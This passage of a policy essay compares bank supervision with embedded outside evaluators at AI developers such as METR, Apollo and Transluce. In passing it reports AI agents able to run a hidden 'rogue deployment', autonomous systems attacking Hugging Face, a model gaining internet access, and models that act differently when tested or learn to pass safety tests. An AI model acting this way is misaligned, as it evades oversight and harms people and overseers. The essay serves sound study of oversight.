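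Outside pressure also favors leniency. A bank that thinks an examiner is too harsh can complain to the agency or to Congress, but hardly anyone outside can see when an examiner is too lenient. When the agencies proposed guidance on commercial property lending in January 2006, members of both parties objected that it would hurt growth, and a House subcommittee held a hearing. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans.

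The two explanations call for different remedies. Moving examiners may help if they grow too close to a bank, but if they are afraid of their own superiors, they will behave in much the same way in a new post.

### Rotation, distance and other remedies

Rotating examiners is the most common safeguard, and SVB provides some evidence for it. The old team had given the bank the top grade for liquidity. Within months of taking over, the new team issued six findings on liquidity. But the new team was also more than twice as large and worked under a stricter programme, so we can't attribute the findings to rotation alone. The handover also had a drawback, because the new examiners needed time to learn about the bank while its condition was getting worse.

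Rotating supervisors had the same drawback at JPMorgan. The New York Fed replaced most of its team there in 2011, partly to prevent close ties with the bank's executives. The new supervisors were still learning about the bank when the London trades grew. Agencies that rotate staff knowingly accept losing some of the soft information that makes on-site supervision useful, and nobody has measured well whether the gain in independence is worth it.

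Moving examiners out of the bank's building, as the New York Fed did, involves a similar trade-off between gathering information and resisting the bank's influence. Beyhaghi and colleagues found small differences between on-site and off-site ratings, which suggest that examiners lose some information when they work off-site but don't show whether they become harder to influence.

Federal law imposes a one-year cooling-off period on senior examiners who leave their agency, during which they can't work for a bank they recently had a leading role in overseeing. If Lucca and his co-authors are right that banks hire examiners for their knowledge, this rule guards against a fairly uncommon problem. It could also make the work less attractive to the people an agency most wants to recruit.

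Cross-firm examinations are more promising, because a team that sees several banks at once can tell when one is unusual. At JPMorgan, such a team recommended examining the office that later lost the money. At SVB, a cross-firm liquidity review in early 2023 found further problems, though too late to help. After the 2008 crisis, the Fed built its whole programme for the eight most important US banks on such comparisons, which are made by committees of supervisors, economists and market specialists. An examiner can also raise a worry informally before putting it to the bank.

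This should reduce the fear of being overruled, and Tarullo thinks the programme is better placed than others to discover new risks. He also says it is hard to evaluate, and that some participants told him it had become rigid. Extending it to thousands of smaller banks would take far more expert staff than the agencies have. In April 2026 the Fed instead began to require specific approval for every cross-firm examination.

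Two other proposals deal with *q* more directly. One, which the GAO suggested in some form after the 2023 failures, is a fixed procedure for handling an examiner's request to escalate, with named officials and a deadline. It would show who had delayed, though it would not make anyone braver. In the other, which is Tarullo's own, an AI model would search banks' data and confidential documents for warning signs, and supervisors would have to record what they did about each one. An examiner would then need a reason to ignore a risk that was not on the checklist. Nobody has tested this, but the fact that a model's warning was ignored at SVB suggests that the duty to respond would matter more than the quality of the warning.

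### Closing and avoiding findings in 2025 and 2026

US agencies have since decided that examiners were writing too many findings. Officials say examiners have become too preoccupied with process, according to the Miami Herald's *Factbox-How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision*. The Fed has limited the use of "matters requiring attention", the most common kind of finding, and the agencies have cut the number and scope of examinations, according to The Daily Herald's *As Fed leashes bank examiners, Wall Street pushes for more wins*. Bowman also plans to cut the Fed's supervision and regulation staff by about 30%, and experienced staff have left.

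The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing Reuters, reports that examiners now often raise concerns in conversation when they would once have sent a formal letter. It adds that the administration has closed nearly all the pending issues raised by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose main concern is protecting bank customers rather than keeping banks sound. Sources told Reuters reporters Anand and Nguyen that layoffs and a hiring freeze had also forced regulators to pull back from some examinations.

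Officials and banks argue that examiners pursued paperwork while missing financial dangers, and that the burden held back lending. Republican senators called the process for issuing findings opaque and inconsistent. The Fed's inspector general also found that staff took "several months" to update their records after a bank had resolved a problem (Campbell, 2026, *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings*). Some findings therefore stayed open too long, which could make a bank look worse than it was. Closing such findings faster is good administration.

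Critics reply that weak processes are often the first sign of trouble. Central Banking's *Have regulators gone soft on enforcement?* objects to a new instruction that examiners not give excessive attention to procedures and documentation that pose no material risk. Record-keeping rules help supervisors see what a firm is doing, and they make misconduct harder to hide. In The American Prospect's *Making Banking Supervision Suck Again* (2025), the law professor Jeremy Kress argues that cutting staff and restricting what they may do is how one would hollow out an agency. Tarullo accepts that examiners have sometimes made needless demands, but he considers the exclusive focus on material financial risk "badly misguided".

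The number of open findings can't settle this argument, because it falls when banks fix their problems but also when examiners close findings early or raise the same concerns only in conversation. Better ratings are equally ambiguous. Campbell (2026) reports in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* that about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, up sharply from 2024, but the Fed has also relaxed the definition.

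Raising a problem informally also makes it harder to escalate later. SVB's examiners mentioned its interest rate problems informally for years but made no formal demand about them until four months before the bank failed.

SVB's failure partly supports both sides. Its examiners wrote many findings about information technology and, in Tarullo's reading, studied how the bank managed its liquidity more closely than how much liquidity it had. A stronger focus on financial risk might have led them to examine the bonds sooner. But SVB's reported capital was well above the minimum, and examiners rated its capital satisfactory until the bank failed. Their first failing grades were for management and governance, areas where US agencies now want examiners to show a material financial risk before they downgrade a bank.

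## What embedded evaluators at AI developers have done so far

In 2026, US agencies cut back bank examinations, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders more access. The first embedded evaluators started only in October, so the record is short, and most of it comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. By then, METR had been reviewing Anthropic's claims about risk for a year.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

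Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first one that METR reviewed concerned sabotage, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later disaster. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other internal material, so it could see what Anthropic had left out of the public version. But the reviewers had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and their methods would not have been reliable if the developer had tried to manipulate the review.

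In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6 (METR 2026). Anthropic sent it a first version dated 11 February and a revision on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision.

A review in May was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research before automating it completely.

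METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

METR expected Anthropic to revise this report too, and wrote a second review that took the expected changes into account. In that version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still had its main objection, which was that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

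These revisions resemble the corrections banks make to their accounts after an examination, but have weaker consequences. A bank that admits a loss has less capital, whereas Anthropic could correct a weak argument without changing the model, which it had already released.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR then asked the same questions of several developers at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

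All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff used the models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without people knowing.

Like a cross-firm bank examination, the assessment let METR see how different companies handled the same danger. But the companies took part voluntarily, whereas a bank can't decline an examination. Redaction was only a minor problem, since METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from what it noted in the report.

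Outside testers spent three weeks at Anthropic and three weeks at OpenAI testing each company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and found new weaknesses in both. METR published the two exercises in March and October 2026. Developers have good reason to want to know about such weaknesses, so these findings may lead to repairs even though the testers have no legal powers. A finding that a profitable model is too dangerous to keep training would be a much harder test of a developer's willingness to act.

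### The September pledges

METR has also tested some models before their release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Such tests can come early enough to affect the release, but they do not cover what happens during training or inside the company.

An attack on Hugging Face, an AI company, made this gap hard to ignore in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's autonomous systems carried it out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, gives three general reasons for wanting evaluators inside:

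- a model may do harm while the developer is using it internally, long before its release;
- the danger may depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model;
- a model may realise that it is being tested and behave differently.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier AI developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever others did (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators were to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent.

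Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both companies also promised evaluators independence in publishing their findings. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". Later that month, OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the principles gives the company time to fix problems before the findings appear.

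The negotiations that followed were about what these promises meant in practice. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would take those secrets to a rival. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

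This fear is reasonable, since an evaluator with employee-like access could learn information very valuable to a competitor. METR had disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information. But barring people from working at two developers at once would make it harder to compare the developers.

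The evaluators have also tried to agree on conditions among themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that later joined OpenAI's programme, is using it to document the conditions of its work there. A common standard lets readers compare evaluations, but a developer can still refuse the conditions.

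### The White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the accord alongside the company's own September pledge. The September pledge of ongoing, employee-like access is much more demanding than a promise to partner with an evaluator, which a company could keep by commissioning a narrow study.

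The accord has deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, so it is too early to judge whether companies have kept to it. Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, criticises the White House's approach in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). His criticism also applies to the evaluators' contracts, because a promise is worth less when the company that made it also decides whether it has kept it.

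### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six researchers received company laptops, office space, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR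 may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted content.

This arrangement comes closest to bank supervision in the access it gives, partly because Anthropic encourages its staff to talk. But the team has only six people, half the New York Fed's average at a large bank in 2014, and can probably cover only a few questions well.

Before the team started, Gyges argued that METR could not meaningfully check Anthropic because it lacked independence, staff and authority. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with employees of some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR has since shown that it will publicly disagree with Anthropic, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months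 to August, so it can afford to hire. But its authority hasn't changed, because Anthropic could still withdraw the access its work depends on.

### What METR published in November

Three weeks after the announcement, METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the most informative test so far of what the public can learn when evaluators have closer access.

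METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

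For this assessment, Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, not only the few narrow categories suggested by the October terms. METR may have done the work under separate terms, but a reader who knew only about the October announcement would have expected to see more of the evidence.

Redactions had little effect on what METR could report in its earlier study of four companies, but they removed most of the best evidence when METR had closer access to one company. Two reports are too few to establish a pattern, and the speed of a company's research is an unusually sensitive subject. Still, a person who knew of past dealings with the companies had made the same complaint to Reuters, that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

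Redaction does more harm here than secrecy does in bank supervision, because no regulatory agency backs the evaluator and publication is one of the few penalties it can impose on the developer (*c* in the first section's inequality). If outsiders can't see the evidence, the developer can more easily dismiss a critical conclusion as a difference of opinion.

The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined Anthropic's August assessment of its own models. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with inside access should be able to add this kind of judgement, because a company has an interest in interpreting its own thresholds in its favour. The judgement became public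 113 days after 15 July, which is a long time when models improve every few weeks.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a different task. The table compares these organisations with METR's team at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and developer | Team and time | Subject | Main terms |
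|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams; no veto on publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring systems | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
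| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | No payment; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers; some findings public |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI gave the four organisations different subjects, so they can hardly check each other's work.

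Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of access in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. They can also review selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its work is safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

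OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and office space, but does not pay Transluce or its staff. This removes one of the conflicts of interest that corrupted factory audits in Gujarat. However, OpenAI still chose the evaluator, whereas the Gujarat trial assigned auditors at random. Each member of Transluce's team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them over security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

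Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second limit matters a great deal because harm during internal use was one of the main reasons for bringing evaluators inside.

Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions there. This is probably the most useful feature of the arrangement for getting OpenAI to act, because people above the company's managers will learn what Transluce found even if the public does not. But OpenAI still makes the decision, and reporting to the committee works only if the committee is willing to overrule executives.

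Apollo Research also cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it in conversation unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company influence whether Apollo can publish some of the most useful information. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

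Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the arrangement. This safeguard also does the company little harm, because an evaluator can report that the company refused to answer a question without revealing trade secrets. But a company might still refuse if it prefers an occasional complaint about secrecy to the publication of a damaging result.

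Goodfire's work differs from an independent assessment because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's researchers may make the models safer, but a team that helps debug a training run is badly placed to judge that run afterwards.

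The OpenAI pilots are closer to a single bank inspection than to permanent supervision. Transluce's pilot, for example, lasted six weeks, about as long as one American bank examination.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman had promised employee-like access, but Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. This is better evidence than an outside critic's complaint because Transluce has seen the terms and has a reason to keep a good relationship with OpenAI.

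Critics objected most to the limits on talking to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx added that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Bank examiners, by contrast, routinely read what managers write for each other.

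OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for assessing important safety claims.

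Starting with a narrow subject is reasonable because a small team with six weeks can do more with good access to one set of tests than with a little access to everything, and because the company needs to learn how to protect its secrets. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details.

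But this supports the pilots only as a first step and does not show that they keep Altman's September pledge. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning the pledge. He thinks the accord plausibly allows such limited access, and worries that OpenAI is replacing the stronger pledge with the weaker accord. He also welcomes the pilots, because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and chose credible partners. The 2027 assessment should show whether OpenAI is working towards the September pledge or has settled for less.

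### The dismissal of three researchers

By mid-October OpenAI had dismissed three researchers whom it accused of giving METR information that they were not supposed to share. Koch presented the dismissals as punishment of whistleblowers and as evidence that AI companies can't safely police themselves.

Both accounts could be partly right. A company can have a legitimate rule against sharing confidential information with outsiders, and an employee can break it because the official channels seem too slow or too narrow. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the researchers shared and what they had tried first.

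Whoever was right, staff who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator are likely to be careful about what they say to one, even in an approved meeting. The requirement to involve OpenAI before an unapproved conversation adds to this risk, because an employee with a concern about managers may not want them to know who raised it. Von Arx told NPR that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and fear would discourage these conversations first.

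Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to METR, which should make it easier for them to be candid. Whether it does probably won't be clear until an employee tells METR something embarrassing.

### Decisions that evaluators may have changed

Evaluators' effects are easiest to see in documents and tests. Anthropic revised a risk report while METR was reviewing it, and METR expected Anthropic to revise another. METR also lists OpenAI's follow-up to METR's recommendations on experiments for gpt-oss, a model OpenAI released openly in 2025. These changes affect how a company studies or describes a risk. There is no public evidence that an outside evaluator has caused either company to delay a release, stop a training run or give up a profitable use of a model.

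OpenAI made decisions of that kind in 2026, but for other reasons and before its November pilots began. According to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, August 2026), the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning on 18 August. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

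The same is true of Anthropic's decision to slow down. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes how, by 25 September, both companies had reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. METR's team did not start at Anthropic until October. Earlier outside reviews could have influenced some of these decisions, but the companies linked the decisions to incidents they had already discovered.

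The pauses will also make it harder to measure what the evaluators achieve later. After the September pause, OpenAI cut off live internet access during frontier training, began requiring written safety arguments, and introduced a system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If OpenAI has fewer incidents in 2027 than in 2026, these changes could account for the improvement even if the evaluators contributed nothing. The incidents also helped the evaluators get access, just as supervisors spend more time at banks already in trouble.

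A difference-in-differences comparison would need a similar developer that had comparable incidents and made comparable repairs but did not let evaluators in. With so few frontier AI developers, there may be no such company. Researchers will probably have to search dated records instead for cases in which an evaluator raised a specific problem and the developer then made a decision it had not already planned.

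Evaluators could also deter a developer from taking risks, and that deterrence would leave no record. The effect is probably not large so far, because the teams are small, cover a limited range of subjects and can't impose penalties themselves.

Embedded evaluators have no powers of their own, but they may bring about penalties indirectly. According to NPR, METR's November report on Anthropic raised concerns about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people in the field called for new regulation. If legislators acted on such a report, evaluators would have changed developers' behaviour. This route is slower and less certain than a supervisor's order to one bank, but it could affect every developer at once.

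It is also unclear how well anyone can audit AI safety yet. Cotra points out that companies do not normally make precise, standard safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model can do well on a safety test because it learned to pass in training. Six more evaluators would not solve that problem, though access to training data and internal tests could help researchers develop better measures.

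Apollo's and Transluce's reports will be the first real results from the OpenAI pilots. Transluce's six weeks should end in mid-January. Apollo's four months should end in about mid-March, if its team started when OpenAI announced the programme. Transluce's work will finish after the accord's first deadline, and Apollo's will finish after both deadlines, so companies may have to show that they have engaged evaluators before there is evidence of what those evaluators can do.

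## How far the bank evidence applies to AI developers

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can report what they find, but neither company has to act on it. Several authors want public supervisors with legal powers there as well, and they take bank supervision as their main model. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Closer supervision has made banks take less risk.
2. It worked because supervisors could see private information and make a bank act on it.
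3. AI developers resemble banks in the ways that make supervision necessary. They are complex, they change quickly, and outsiders bear much of the harm when something goes wrong.
4. Public supervisors with similar access and powers would therefore make AI developers take less risk.

The first step has good support for small and medium-sized banks but much less for the largest ones. The second is plausible, though few of the studies separate the effect of information from the effect of power. The third seems mostly right. The argument is weakest in moving to the fourth, because supervisors may not be able to do much good at a firm that badly needs supervision. Rules for AI developers are hard to write because nobody is sure what to measure and the technology keeps changing, and supervisors would face the same two problems.

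### What the proposals ask for

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes supervision as the power to gather information combined with discretion to act on it. Wills's scheme starts with a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would get regular reports, and could ask for more, sit in on internal meetings and interview employees at any level. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

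On-site supervision would cover models the public has not heard of. Supervisors would learn about new capabilities before the developer announced them, and could watch how it used its models internally.

In the full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills recommends supervision only when three conditions are met: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could actually achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three. The bank evidence is mainly relevant to the third.

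In an essay on the online forum LessWrong, Bennett builds on Wills's work and argues for "dedicated continuous supervision", in which supervisors gather information all year and each team concentrates on one company. Bennett thinks supervisors don't have to work on site, because nearly everything in finance can be done remotely and AI is probably similar. They should see whatever evidence the developer's own safety team relies on, including models' written reasoning, logs of their output and versions of a model trained without safety refusals. They would probably not need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Supervisors would first check how the company manages risk, then investigate further if something looked odd, for example by trying to repeat a surprising test result.

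Such teams are expensive, so Bennett thinks they make sense only where accidents are very damaging and firms are few. Bennett counts eight US bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve's fullest programme, 54 American nuclear power plants, and three to six US companies at the frontier of AI. Financial regulators usually charge the firms they oversee, and AI supervision could be funded the same way. Bennett also warns that finance and nuclear power may have this kind of supervision for political reasons, so its use there does not prove that it works.

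Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, made the third proposal in *The Wall Street Journal* on 18 May 2026. Peter Conti-Brown also co-wrote a history of American bank supervision. The professors prefer a supervisor to product-safety laws or an agency that approves products, as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. According to passages quoted in *Experts Everywhere*, a blog post attacking the idea, industry fees could fund the supervisor. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would be "insulated from day-to-day political pressure".

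Conti-Brown and Werbach also point out that banks tell supervisors things they could never safely publish. This is probably the best argument for placing officials where evaluators now work. A supervisor with legal powers could read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November report, keep it confidential and still require a change.

### Secrets, staff and slower progress

*Experts Everywhere* objects that AI software is too important to national security to share with officials, given Chinese espionage and the government's record of leaks. Wills partly agrees, since supervisors with access to a developer's secrets would be a target for hackers. Bennett responds that supervisors should examine models at the developer's offices and never take a copy away. That would protect the model, but not what officials write down or remember when they change jobs. However, a developer already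 trusts many employees with the same material, so a small team working on the company's machines should add only a modest risk.

Finding staff looks harder. Wills says governments would have to compete with AI companies for technical talent, and hopes that public service and real authority can partly make up for lower pay. The US government's AI testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year. At an assumed $400,000 per expert, including equipment and office space, the whole budget would pay for 25 people, or about four for each of six developers. By comparison, the New York Fed's teams at its largest banks averaged twelve people, plus specialists.

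Supervision could also slow down useful work. Wills concedes that supervisors might be overzealous and that companies might not know how to comply, but argues that the alternative is often worse, because legislators would have to write rigid rules before anyone understood the risks. The bank studies don't settle this. Lending dipped after Italian inspections but rose when stricter agencies took over American thrifts, and neither result shows how much would be lost by delaying a new AI model. Delay could also let an unsupervised rival take the lead, so the industry as a whole might not be safer even if the supervised company were.

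Another objection is that bank supervisors failed in 2023. *Experts Everywhere* cites Signature and First Republic, which collapsed even though examiners could look inside them. Tarullo notes that Congress held a hearing titled "A Failure of Supervision" two months after the first failures. These cases can't show how often supervision fails, but they are evidence against a simple version of the proposal, in which access is enough. An AI supervisor might well be as slow to act as Silicon Valley Bank's examiners were if its officials were cautious and needed agreement from Washington.

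### The testing centre and the White House

Political control is a practical concern in the United States. The testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a division of the Commerce Department. It assesses new AI models but doesn't supervise the companies that make them. In November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, said that officials at the centre had recently been told to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

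A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a similar account from The Information. The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The Commerce Secretary had invited the adviser and the director to help manage the centre about six months before.

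Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, both of which it needs. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired and dismissed a director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now filling in.

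The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The reason isn't public, so we can't assume that the White House ordered it. But outsiders can't tell whether the centre has found nothing alarming or is withholding what it found. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but it might not stop others from directing its work as easily as they can now.

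Conti-Brown and Werbach's plan would help with funding, since fees don't depend on annual appropriations from Congress. It would give less protection against political pressure, because a president who can remove an agency's leaders can usually influence what its staff work on. Bank supervisors narrowed their examinations after a change of leadership, even though they have fee income and long traditions of independence.

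### Licensed verifiers in place of supervisors

In July 2026, representatives of both parties in Congress also introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would leave most oversight of AI developers to private organisations. According to its official summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on the developers that spend most on AI. PolicyRisk gives the thresholds for a "very large" developer as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

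The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says the bill would create two outside checks. The government would license independent verification organisations, which would judge whether each very large developer has an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk. A separate auditor would certify that each large developer follows its own plan. The Commerce Department would set the licensing criteria and would step in only if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

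This sensibly separates the two questions, since a developer can follow a bad plan perfectly. The Commerce Department's role is more worrying. If its only strong power applies to an imminent catastrophe, it will have little power to address lesser problems, much like the OCC in its early years.

A second difficulty is conflict of interest. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that under this bill and similar ones, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Gujarat's factory auditors had the same conflict. The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated the risk. That gives insurers a good reason to assess it honestly, but they normally set prices using past losses, and no such record exists for catastrophic AI losses.

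OpenAI has endorsed the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). After the attack on Hugging Face, one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill's 23 July referral to two committees as the latest step. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers.

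OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power the government should have over model releases. OpenAI published a plan in June that would require the federal testing centre to evaluate models before release (analysed in Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Only Anthropic's proposal would give the government a power comparable to a bank supervisor's.

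### Conditions that helped supervisors at banks

**Legal power.** Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026) summarizes recent research finding that enforcement actions restrain banks' dividends and risk-taking. Evaluators at AI developers can't take such actions. The closest parallel in the bank evidence is the ninth district after its thrift supervisors left. The remaining examiners did not prevent a rise in risky lending there, though they also visited less often. Because evaluators lack enforcement powers, we should be less confident that they will affect AI developers as supervisors affected banks. This also strengthens the case for giving somebody legal powers.

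Bank examiners have a more widely agreed measure of risk than AI evaluators do. Examiners argue about how to value a loan, but they agree that a borrower who stops paying is a bad sign, and the loan's outcome usually shows who was right. Khan finds no accepted way to measure a model's potential to escape human control, or how much AI is speeding up its own development. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended, and that there is little agreement on the key risks.

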